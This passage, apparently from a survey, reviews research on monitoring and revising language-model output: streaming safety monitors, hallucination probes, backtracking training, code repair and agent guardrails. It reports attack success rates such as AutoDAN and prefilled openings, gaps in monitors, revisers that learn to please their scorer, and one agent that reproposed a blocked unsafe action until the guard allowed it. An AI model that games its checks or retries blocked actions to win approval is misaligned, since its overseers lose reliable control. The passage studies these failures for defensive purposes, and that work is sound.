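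When the researchers used the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, StreamGuard intervened in time on more unsafe replies (95.1%, up from 92.6%) but also flagged more benign replies in a difficult test set (6.8%, up from 4.5%).

A forecast fits awkwardly into a revision loop because a reviser can't repair a sentence that contains nothing wrong yet, and feedback would have to describe a fault the model might never commit. Going back a little and generating a different continuation, or stopping, would make more sense. StreamGuard's evaluation covers only whether and when it raises a flag.

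### How far to trust the monitors' results

| Monitor | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.2%, after seeing 18% of the tokens on average | 2.3% |
| SentGuard, 4B | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, 95.1% in all | 4.5% |

The monitors were tested on different data, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Even for one monitor, SentGuard, the false-alarm rate ranges from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, with an average of 7.4% over five test sets. GPT-5.5, a general model that received instructions but no special training, did worse on Safe-RLHF. It flagged 29.3% of the safe replies at some point and caught fewer of the unsafe ones within two sentences than SentGuard did.

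The Streaming Content Monitor's results look best, but about 44% of the replies in its data are harmful. If only 10 in 1,000 were harmful, the monitor would stop about 10 harmful replies and 23 benign ones at the same error rates, so around 70% of the interruptions would be mistakes. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies in that data answer innocent prompts, which is the more common situation when a bank's assistant makes a mistake.

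StreamGuard's timing test contains 813 replies, all unsafe. A monitor that flagged everything at the first word would get a perfect score, so the false-alarm figure from a separate test is essential. In 91% of the replies, the first sentence is the unsafe one. The test therefore shows that StreamGuard recognises replies that start badly, but it provides little evidence about replies that become unsafe later.

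### Hallucination probes stop without revising

Invented facts are harder to catch than insults or dangerous instructions, because a false date looks just like a true one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for them. These are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations as it produces each token and add almost no computation. They trained the probes to recognise fabricated names, dates and citations, using about 25,000 replies that Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled with the help of web searches.

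Those labels contain errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. These errors limit both what the probes can learn and how accurately researchers can evaluate them.

On long replies, the best probes gave a fabricated item, such as a name or date, a higher score than a genuine one about 90% of the time. With a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine items, they caught about 70% of the fabricated ones. The 10% rate applies to each item, so a long reply is much more likely than that to contain a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a reply with 20 genuine items would have an 88% chance of containing at least one.

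Obeso and colleagues then used the probes to halt generation. When any token's score crossed the threshold, the system dropped the answer and replied with something like "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this impractical.

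Abstaining is reasonable when the answer is a single fact, such as a date, because the reply contains nothing else worth keeping if that fact is wrong. In a long reply with one doubtful date, abstaining would discard everything else, so rewriting one sentence might be better. The probe shows where to rewrite but provides no evidence about the right date.

### Starting again after a reset

A monitor that only stops the text leaves the user with part of a reply. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead taught models to produce a special reset token after an unsafe beginning. The software discards everything before the token and delivers what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, so the second attempt can take account of the first, unlike a retry from scratch.

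In the first of two training stages, the researchers took unsafe replies from existing safety data, cut each one short at a point where a classifier already judged it unsafe, and trained the model to continue with the reset token and a safe reply. They left the unsafe part out of the training objective so that the model would not learn to write it. After this stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts.

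The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. In some pairs, the better reply began unsafely, reset and then answered safely, while the worse one was the complete unsafe reply. In others, the better reply was safe and uninterrupted, while the worse one began safely, reset and then gave an unsafe answer. Llama's reset rate rose to 49.9%.

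On 1,033 prompts designed to draw out harmful content, Llama gave unsafe replies to 1.5% when trained with resets and 5.2% when trained on the same data without them. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% and 10.8%. The gap was larger when the models sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Llama then gave unsafe replies to 2.8% of the prompts with resets and 14.4% without them.

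Zhang and colleagues also had the ordinary models write two replies and kept the safer one. It was still less safe than a single reply from a model trained to reset. For this kind of fault, retrying with the bad beginning still in context seems to work better than making a second independent attempt, though the special training may account for some of the difference.

Resets also helped against deliberate attacks. When the attacker could write the opening words of the reply, resets cut the success rate against Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%. AutoDAN, an automated method for rewriting prompts, still succeeded 37% of the time, down from 84%.

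The safety figures warrant caution for two reasons. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the training examples and evaluated the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce text that it rates as safe. Llama also reset on half of the prompts, although the ordinary version was unsafe on only about one in twenty, so many resets probably discarded acceptable text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such false alarms.

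Those false alarms slowed the system. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final response, and the system produced 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown at a similar level of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset. On a general helpfulness test scored out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

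### Replacing only the faulty part

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *BSAFE* that a model should replace only the faulty passage, because starting again over one offensive comment, for example, could waste pages of correct code. A model trained with their method produces a token that names the kind of violation, copies out the faulty passage, produces a second token and writes a replacement. It then continues the reply.

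To teach this, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which the answer turned harmful at some point, with a safe substitute for each harmful passage. They mixed in general instructions and maths problems to preserve the trained model's other abilities.

One test of BSAFE used 100 replies whose openings were helpful at first and then turned toxic. Gemma 2 9B went on to produce harmful text in 52% of cases. Training it with an earlier resetting method lowered this to 45%, and training it with BSAFE lowered it to 9%. The test is small and closely resembles BSAFE's training data, and the resetting method was not the one from Zhang and colleagues, so the result does not show that partial replacement beats their version of resetting. On a separate public set of 300 harmful requests, BSAFE lowered the rate from 61.0% to 5.7%.

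BSAFE training reduced the quality of a model's answers more than the first tests suggested. BSAFE barely changed scores on two sets of maths problems, and Sel and colleagues concluded that it does not degrade usefulness. An overlapping team later trained a model on the same kind of data and compared its answers to ordinary chat requests with those of a standard model. A stronger model acting as judge preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers only 28.2% of the time. Stable maths scores are therefore weak evidence that a safety method has not affected the rest of a model's writing.

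### Naming the violation and the distance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) blamed the generic, low-quality answers in the older training data. They instead took good answers from the model itself and inserted a violation at a plausible point in each. Because they had the original answer, they knew exactly how much text to delete and had a suitable continuation. With this data, the judge's preferences split almost evenly, 49.4% to 50.6%.

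They also simplified the repair. The model produces one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the output and appends whatever the model writes next. As with resets, the deleted text stays in the model's context.

To compare how much text each method wastes, suppose that a reply should be 320 tokens long and that the model writes a faulty 20-token sentence after 250 acceptable tokens. (These figures are invented.) Resetting and writing a complete new reply takes 271 extra tokens. BSAFE takes 42, because the model writes the faulty sentence twice and adds two special tokens. Giving the distance instead of repeating the sentence takes 22.

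A second training stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a critic (another language model) looks for violations, and the model receives a reward for each outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| A clean reply with no deletion | +1 |
| A violation that the model leaves in place | −1 |
| A deletion of text that had nothing wrong with it | −0.5 |
| A deletion of a violation, followed by a good continuation | +1 |
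| A deletion of a violation, followed by an unsafe or poor continuation | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it deletes something. If every continuation is good, deleting earns more on average once the chance of a violation is above about 43%. If half of the continuations fail, the threshold rises to about 52%. A corrected violation also earns no less reward than a clean reply, which is fine if the user never sees the violation, but not if it has already appeared on the screen.

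Much depends on the critic, which was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples. But all of these examples seem to have contained violations of some severity, so the result is little evidence of how often the critic would flag text without violations.

In one attack, harmful text appears partway through the reply and the model has to respond to it. Across five models, ordinary versions failed 68 to 81% of the time. Training on the new, better examples of backtracking alone reduced the failure rate to 3 to 6%, and with reinforcement learning added, it was 3 to 7%. With reinforcement learning but no backtracking, the rate was still 61 to 72%. In these results, the better examples account for essentially all of the improvement, although the paper's abstract calls the reinforcement learning stage crucial against this and other attacks.

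### Checking facts sentence by sentence

The backtracking methods rely on the model to detect its own faults. Zhang and colleagues note that this is easier for unsafe text than for factual errors or bad reasoning. Thought-ICS, which a later section covers, tries to find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. For factual errors, *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), an early system, used explicit checks between sentences to stop an early error from leading to others, as when a model writing a biography gives someone the wrong profession and then invents a career to match.

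After each sentence, EVER picks out the details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each one into a yes-or-no question. A model answers the questions from its own knowledge or from search results, and marks each detail as true, false or lacking evidence. EVER corrects false details, rewrites the whole sentence if a detail lacks evidence, and checks the new version before continuing. If a sentence still lacks support, EVER adds a "not sure" warning in long texts and declines to answer in the case of short questions.

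Kang and colleagues tested EVER on 183 biographies and measured the percentage of individual claims that a separate fact-checking system found to be correct:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no correction | 36.8 | 71.8 |
| EVER, answering from the model's own knowledge | 46.7 | 75.2 |
| EVER, answering from search results | 76.9 | 94.5 |
| Retrieval before writing, no correction | 79.4 | 92.7 |
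| Retrieval before writing, and EVER with search results | 86.4 | 95.8 |

Most of the gain came from the search results, which added 30 points for Llama and 19 for GPT-3.5 when the sentence-by-sentence procedure stayed the same. Giving Llama the documents before it wrote worked slightly better than correcting what it had written, and doing both worked best. A system that can retrieve the right documents should probably do so before the first draft.

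The benefit of correcting early is less clear. Without search, EVER scored 72.9 with a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, while Chain-of-Verification, which checks and revises after the draft is complete, scored 71.4 with the same model. The 1.5-point difference on 183 biographies could easily be due to chance, especially since the second score comes from another paper. Early correction should matter more in reasoning, where each step depends on the last. EVER beat CRITIC, which corrects the whole chain of reasoning at once, on questions that required several facts, but the methods also differ in other ways.

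The measure is the share of claims that are correct, so a rewrite can raise the score by removing a doubtful claim as well as by correcting it. A shorter, vaguer biography can therefore score higher than an informative one.

EVER is also slow, because every sentence needs several model calls and possibly several searches. The probes from Obeso and colleagues could speed it up by limiting the searches to suspicious details. At their current accuracy, however, the probes would miss about 30% of the fabricated details and still trigger searches for many genuine ones.

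### Rewriting tokens in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, using words on both sides as context, rather than writing from left to right. This makes very local revision possible. In remasking, the system turns some of the filled positions back into blanks, often those whose tokens the model gave the lowest probability, and the model predicts them again.

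However, a token can have low probability and still be correct, for example when the model splits probability between two words that would both be right. Predicting a correct token again may replace it with a wrong one. If 78% of a model's answers are already right, then by the break-even rule from the previous section, remasking would need a fix rate about 3.5 times its break rate to avoid a loss. Revision by remasking takes little compute, but it still needs a check that distinguishes wrong tokens from uncertain ones.

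### Text that the user has already seen

Removing words from a screen does not help once the user has read them, copied them or acted on them. A speech system cannot delete words it has already spoken, nor can a program delete text it has already passed on.

Backtracking is invisible to the user only if the buffer of unsent text is at least as long as the deletion. Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer for their 2026 method. With a buffer of 50 tokens and a deletion of 80, the user would already have seen the first 30. A reset discards everything written so far and can come at any point before the reply ends, so the software would have to hold back the entire reply to hide every discarded word. The extra second that Zhang and colleagues measured is the delay before the first word that isn't discarded, and does not include the time spent holding back the full reply.

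A StreamGuard detection counts as on time if the flag comes by the end of the unsafe sentence, but by then a system without a buffer would have shown nearly all of that sentence. SentGuard avoids this by holding each sentence until it passes the check. However, it can't change a sentence after releasing it, so if the fourth sentence reveals that the first was misleading, the model can only add a correction.

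How much text to hold back depends on the fault. The bank in the earlier example could check for eight-digit numbers with a delay of a few tokens. The rule about fees requires the reply to mention the conditions, which might come in any later sentence, so the bank would have to buffer the whole reply before it could tell that they were missing.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

The tests mostly use toxic or dangerous content, or invented facts. None covers omissions like the missing fee condition, or a company's private rules. Those rules would also be harder to add to a backtracking model than to a monitor, because backtracking requires training the model that writes the text, which a company that rents its model from a provider often can't do. SentGuard and StreamGuard read only the text, so they work with any model.

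The monitors' tests also don't cover revision. Yu and colleagues say that a flag could lead to blocking or revision, but they measure only detection and the text saved by stopping, not the quality of a revised reply. A developer who added a reviser to one of these monitors would know roughly how often it would run, but almost nothing about its fix and break rates. On Safe-RLHF, for example, SentGuard would interrupt 15.2% of safe replies. How much that matters depends on whether the model would replace a sound sentence with an equally good one.

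These experiments also do not show what happens when a model deletes a passage, writes another faulty one and has to go back again, with both failed versions still in its context. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one reset per reply so that existing training methods could teach it, and the text after a reset was almost always safe. EVER usually needed only one round to remove statements that contradicted its evidence, though claims without evidence were harder to eliminate. These results suggest that one correction is often enough when the fault is obvious or the evidence is at hand. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues on whole drafts, removing earlier failures helped models that were stuck produce something new, so keeping failed versions may become a disadvantage after the first attempt.

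## Experiments comparing revision with a fresh attempt

A loop that revises a draft three times has four chances to produce something acceptable, so it will usually beat a system that writes one draft and stops. That comparison doesn't show that the feedback helped, because the loop might have done as well by discarding each failed draft and starting over. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls the positive results for code repair strong when the feedback comes from running the program. But *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) says such systems are usually compared with a single attempt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) argues that revision should instead be compared with fresh attempts that use the same amount of generated text.

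A revision prompt adds the failed draft, a statement that it failed, and a description of the fault. Each of these could improve or worsen the next output, and few experiments test their effects separately.

### RAIL Guard's three methods

Verma and colleagues compared revision with retrying on ordinary replies as well as code. They collected 4,276 replies from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to questions about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. Their software, RAIL Guard, scored each reply from 0 to 10 on eight qualities: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and usefulness to the user. The overall score was below 7 for 426 replies (10.0%).

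All 426 then went through three methods, each with up to three tries. In the first, the original model answered again without feedback. In the second, it received its draft and RAIL Guard's evaluation, and rewrote the draft. In the third, a separate model tuned for safety rewrote the draft, using a prompt that contained the evaluation and required the rewrite to satisfy all eight qualities. GPT-5.2 also rated each reply's usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original replies averaged 4.70.

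| Method | Drafts that reached 7 | Median tries | Average final score | Rated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 3 | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Same model, with feedback | 60.3% | 2 | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Safety-tuned reviser, with feedback | 96.9% | 2 | 7.24 | 3.65 |

The paper's main comparison is 96.9% against 49.1%, and it presents the gap as the benefit of feedback. But the two methods use different models as well as different prompts. To measure how much the feedback contributed, the researchers would also have needed to test the safety-tuned model on the original questions from scratch. A model trained and instructed to satisfy the scorer might have passed most of the time without seeing a failed draft.

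The first two rows differ only in the prompt. Feedback brought 257 of the 426 drafts up to the threshold, compared with 209 for retrying, and it needed fewer tries. The difference is probably not due to chance. However, the average final score was practically the same, so lower scores among other drafts must have offset the extra passes. A developer who only needs drafts to clear a fixed threshold would prefer feedback, but it offers little advantage to one who cares about average quality.

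The plain retries also control for noise in the scoring. Verma and colleagues chose these drafts because they had scored badly, but a few probably scored low by chance and would have scored better on a second attempt whatever the method. Without the retry condition, researchers would have attributed that improvement to revision.

### What the RAIL Guard scores measure

Of all 4,276 replies, 93.0% fell short on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity, but only 0.9% on safety. Verma and colleagues attribute the first three shortfalls to the way language models work and say that rewriting can't fix them. It seems just as likely that the scorer marks replies down for not citing sources and mentioning the AI's role, even where few readers would want them to. Programming answers made up 175 of the 426 low-scoring drafts and were the hardest to raise to a score of 7, whichever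 method was used.

Same-model revision left 169 drafts below the threshold, and the paper attributes 112 of those failures to the same three qualities. When the researchers counted only the other five qualities, retrying succeeded for 79.8% of drafts and same-model revision for 86.6%, so the advantage of feedback shrank from 11 percentage points to 7. Some drafts may have met that easier standard before any retry or revision, which would inflate both success rates.

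The paper's regression rate of 12.4% is the 21 drafts that revision made worse divided by the 169 failures. As a share of all 426 drafts, it would be about 5%. Neither number is a break rate as this reference uses the term, because every draft had already failed the check. A rewrite that lost a useful detail but passed the scorer would count as a success.

The safety-tuned reviser's rewrites lowered rated utility, an average of helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone, by 22.3%. They also differed more in meaning from the original drafts than the same-model rewrites did (a similarity of 0.758 compared with 0.872). In the bank example, a reply such as "Fees may apply, so please check your terms" reveals nothing private and omits no condition of a stated fee, but it doesn't answer the customer's question. Verma and colleagues recommend the safety-tuned reviser for high-stakes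 uses, but that advice is doubtful for healthcare or law, where a vague answer can also do harm.

RAIL Guard's scorer selected the drafts, supplied the feedback and decided whether each rewrite had succeeded, so a reviser could do well by learning which text gets high scores. A later section covers experiments where this happens. All three researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, the company that makes RAIL Guard, and they acknowledge that the scores still need to be compared with human judgement. The utility ratings are somewhat more independent because they came from a separate judge, GPT-5.2, although that model had also written some of the drafts.

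In a separate experiment with tool-using models, checking each action before it ran reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%, and letting the model revise blocked plans reduced it to 7.1%. The further reduction from revision was not statistically significant (p = 0.614).

### Repairing code and sampling it again

Program tests are a more objective check than RAIL Guard's scorer. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP Sanitized (257). When a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, the failed program and the error message, and wrote a corrected version, up to four times per problem. Arimbur also had four of the models write five fresh programs for each HumanEval problem, and counted the problem as solved if any passed.

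| Model | First attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | Five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
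| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | not tested |

On MBPP the gains from repair were larger, between 16 and 30 percentage points. Arimbur concludes that repair improves every model, but scores could not fall under this design, because a program that passes leaves the loop and later repairs cannot break it. The same tests guide the repair and decide success, so the results apply best where the tests cover everything the program has to do.

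The first repair accounted for most of the fixes. Across all seven models, 229 first attempts at HumanEval problems failed. The first repair fixed 78 of them (34%), the second fixed 21 of the remaining 151 (14%), the third 16 of 130 (12%) and the fourth 4 of 114 (4%). The fix-and-break recursion assumes a constant fix rate, so a forecast based on the first repair would have been much too optimistic here.

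Repair success seems to depend heavily on what the error message contains. Models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the program refers to something it never defined, and about 66% of syntax errors. Messages for both kinds of error point to the fault. Assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives the wrong result, produce messages with little information about the cause. Models repaired only about 45% of these on HumanEval, though about 63% on MBPP's shorter problems.

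Some of the errors the models repaired were formatting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, partly because its first score was low. It sometimes mixed its reasoning with the code, and the answer-extraction program couldn't always separate them. A better extraction program could have fixed those failures without another call to the model.

### Is repair better than resampling?

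Repair outperformed five fresh samples for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, matched them for Qwen3 32B, and did worse for Llama 3.1 8B. Arimbur infers that stronger models gain more from an error message, while weaker ones gain more from the variety of fresh attempts. This explanation is plausible and agrees with an earlier study by Olausson and colleagues, which found that repair helped GPT-4 but often did not help weaker models.

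The differences are small, though. The 2.4-point gap for Llama 3.3 70B amounts to four problems. When Arimbur reran that model with other repair prompts, its first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1%, even though the repair prompt doesn't affect the first attempt. The two methods also differed in more than the feedback, because repair always used the model's most likely words while the fresh samples used random variation.

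Asking the model to reason about the error before fixing it made a larger difference. With this prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.3% after two repairs, compared with 87.8% when it received only the error message and a request for corrected code. Part of that gap comes from variation in the first attempts, but repair also produced a larger improvement (12.2 points compared with 6.7). The standard prompt used for the fresh samples asked only for code, so a fair comparison would need to ask the model to reason in both methods.

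Arimbur also reports that repair always used fewer tokens, with savings of 11 to 54%. This probably reflects the rule for stopping. The repair loop ended as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling appears to have drawn all five programs for every problem, including those solved by the first. For Llama 3.3 70B, resampling used 231,000 tokens for 820 programs, or about 282 each. If it had also stopped at the first success, and its first sample had succeeded as often as the first attempt in the repair test, it would have needed at most 1.7 programs per problem:

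1 + 4 × (1 − 0.829) ≈ 1.7

That comes to roughly 78,000 tokens for resampling, compared with 112,000 for repair. By the same calculation, resampling also uses fewer tokens for the other three models. This estimate assumes that programs for hard problems are no longer than average. But it makes sense that resampling would use fewer tokens, because a fresh prompt doesn't include the failed program and the error message.

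### Placebo feedback

A placebo prompt looks like feedback but contains no useful information, so it can separate the effect of information from the effect of being asked again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* applied this idea to code models of three sizes. For models below 7 billion parameters, sampling again from the original prompt was more accurate than repair and used fewer tokens. Explaining how the program had failed gave no detectable improvement over saying only that it was wrong.

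The paper's explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a failed draft. Adding experience retrieved from other tasks made no measurable difference, which suggests that the harm comes from the model's own failed program rather than from longer prompts in general. The exact copies that Yen and colleagues found in their coding tests, described earlier, are presumably an extreme form of anchoring.

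Anchoring may depend more on which model is used than on its size. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) had models write tests over several rounds and measured how many faulty programs the tests could detect, using programs withheld from the feedback. With the number of attempts held equal, it compared plain resampling, real feedback, and a placebo that kept the history and rough signs of progress but removed the details of which tests had worked.

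| Change compared with plain resampling | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | −6.11 points | +2.73 points |
| Placebo feedback | −6.24 points | +3.23 points |

Feedback made Qwen2.5 worse and Qwen3.5 better, but placebo feedback had almost exactly the same effect on each. Scores with real feedback were 0.13 points higher than with the placebo for Qwen2.5 and 0.50 points lower for Qwen3.5, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Another analysis in the paper found an advantage of about 2 points for real feedback with Qwen2.5, which is still small compared with the 11 points the model lost with the placebo prompt in the same analysis.

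The placebo suggests that Qwen3.5's gain over resampling came from the history or the rough progress signals rather than the detailed feedback. A developer who had tested only Qwen3.5 against resampling would have credited the detailed feedback. The researchers added the placebo analysis after the main experiment, so it deserves less confidence than a planned test. The result also doesn't extend to feedback that describes the repair, because knowing which tests caught a fault is less informative than knowing what a correct test would look like.

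### Feedback from a logic solver

A logic solver can give more precise feedback than a short error message. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate puzzles and reasoning problems into answer set programming, a language of logical rules that allows exceptions. For example, a program might include the rule that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin. The solver Clingo then works out which conclusions satisfy all the rules. The model reads Clingo's output and either approves the answer or revises the program, up to ten times.

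Across five models and 1,000 problems, average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with it. Runs averaged about two revisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged fewer than one and reached 93.9% accuracy, while DeepSeek V3, the only model not trained for extended reasoning, averaged more than five and reached 45.0%.

Ishay and Lee call revision the main reason for the system's performance. Their experiment compares it only with stopping after the first program, however, and never with writing a new program whenever the solver reports an error. Their breakdown of the remaining errors suggests that this missing comparison could matter. It covers four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles:

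| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 360 | 18 |
| Takes too long | 17 | 9 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Produces a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in syntax. A fresh attempt would probably have avoided many of those errors too, although a model that consistently misuses an operator needs the error message to correct it. The number of programs with no solution hardly changed, and Ishay and Lee point out that the solver gives almost no feedback in those cases. Its output shows that the rules contradict each other but not which ones.

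The number of wrong solutions rose slightly, presumably because some programs that could not run at first ran after revision but were wrong. This matters to a user because a program with invalid syntax fails visibly, while a wrong solution looks like any other answer.

### Wrong answers that the model approved

Clingo can establish what follows from a program, but not whether the program represents the original question. The model has to decide that by itself, and it sometimes approves a wrong answer:

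| Model | Approved answers | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 958 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 938 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 667 | 37.3% |

Even with the solver, then, a model's approval does not prove that an answer is correct. DeepSeek V3 approved the fewest answers, yet those it approved had the highest error rate of any model's, so approving few answers did not make its approvals reliable. Where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, a system built on such a model would need another check before delivery. The next section covers models that judge their own work without outside evidence.

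Revision also lowered the accuracy of three of the five models on questions where a conclusion counts as valid if at least one consistent reading of the rules supports it. DeepSeek V3 fell from 71.0% to 55.3% over an average of 4.6 revisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.5% to 93.8%, and DeepSeek R1 from 76.5% to 73.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly and o4-mini rose from 59.5% to 84.0%, so the average rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%. A solver's output on these questions can contain several acceptable answers, and a model might treat that as an error and rewrite a correct program. Ishay and Lee do not test this explanation.

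### Removing or falsifying the feedback

If a reviser uses the content of its feedback, replacing that feedback with nonsense should make the results worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this on agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Before each action, a guard predicts the consequences. If the predicted risk is too high, the guard blocks the action and returns an explanation. The agent then proposes another action, which the guard also checks.

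The researchers altered the explanation in five ways. In four, they kept the guard's verdict on each action but deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, or swapped it for filler of about the same length. The fifth reversed both the verdict and the advice, so the guard tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. In a further test, the guard ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment (a sandbox) and reported what happened.

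Each pair in the table gives safety first and task completion second, both out of 100:

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal guard | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed verdict and advice | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

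When unrelated text replaced the guard's explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed the same pattern when the explanation was deleted, replaced with unrelated text or garbled. For these two models, the guard's ability to block was enough to keep the safety gain, and the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its task another way. The same three changes lowered both scores for Gemini, so the explanation's content seems to have contributed to its safety as well.

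The reversed guard has the best safety scores in the table because, as its completion scores show, the agent did almost nothing and so broke few rules. A developer who measured only safety would have chosen the worst guard. Similarly, a developer who looked only at RAIL Guard's pass rate would overlook the loss of utility.

True feedback did not reliably beat predicted feedback either. Reporting the sandbox result improved Gemini's safety by 10 points over the normal guard but barely changed Qwen's or GLM's. A sandbox test covers only one action, so a later action can still break a rule.

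In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let agents choose whether to consult the guard and whether to follow its advice. On office-style tasks, agents changed their next action after 88 to 95% of traceable consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0 to 20%, depending on the model. These percentages have different denominators, but they suggest that a change after feedback is poor evidence that the feedback worked.

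In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and sensibly advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The agent then proposed pouring again with the strip still on. This time the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed it. The run failed both the safety check and the task check. When advice proves impossible to follow, the system should probably call a person or stop, because asking again gives the guard another chance to approve the same action.

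These experiments tested actions rather than drafts of text, and no condition resampled the agent's action without telling it about the block. But they do separate the verdict from the explanation, which are also combined in a text revision loop. A bank could test its own loop by sending some flagged drafts back without the explanation, then comparing the pass rate and how many customers got an answer.

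### When feedback beats a new draw

Revising a flagged draft is better than making a fresh attempt at the same request if the revision is more likely to produce a sound output. The fresh attempt's chance of success is usually below the model's average, because a request that has failed once is more likely to be hard. Revision does better when the feedback adds enough information to outweigh the failed draft's influence on the revision.

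The source of the feedback therefore matters. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared models that tried to improve their answers without comments with models that also received comments. Comments from the same model changed accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 percentage points, depending on the task type. Comments from the best available teacher for each student model added 9.2 to 16.6 points. Selecting the teacher this way makes the result a best case, but it fits the other results. Feedback helps when it contains information that the reviser lacks and can act on.

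Revision is better than a fresh attempt when the check can identify a specific fault, the reviser can use that information, and most of the draft is worth keeping. Examples include an undefined name in a program and the missing fee condition in the bank's reply. The drafter may omit the fee condition again on every fresh attempt, but a reviser that receives the exact condition only has to insert it.

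A fresh attempt is the better choice when the check shows little beyond the fact that the draft failed, the model is small, or the draft rests on a wrong approach. For weaker models, Arimbur suggests combining the methods by repairing errors that come with a clear diagnosis and resampling when the program merely gives the wrong result. The low success rates of later repairs support a similar rule for stronger models of revising once and starting afresh if the draft still fails, although none of these experiments tests that rule directly.

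A fresh attempt can still use what the check found. If the bank's assistant has included an account number, the system can discard the draft and try again with an added instruction to leave account numbers out, without showing the model the failed text. Starting over would be less suitable when the first draft contains a lot of sound material that a second attempt might lose.

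## Experiments in which a model checks its own work

In self-checking, a model judges its own draft without test results, retrieved documents or a second model, so it has no information that it lacked when drafting. A second look may still help, since a model can detect a fault in a finished text that it failed to avoid while writing. The published results conflict, partly because researchers tested very different tasks and partly because some early experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

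### Self-Refine and the kinds of fault a model can see

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs. It writes a draft, then feedback that should name a specific phrase and a specific change, and then a new draft. The loop runs for up to four rounds, and the model sees all its earlier drafts and feedback each time. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

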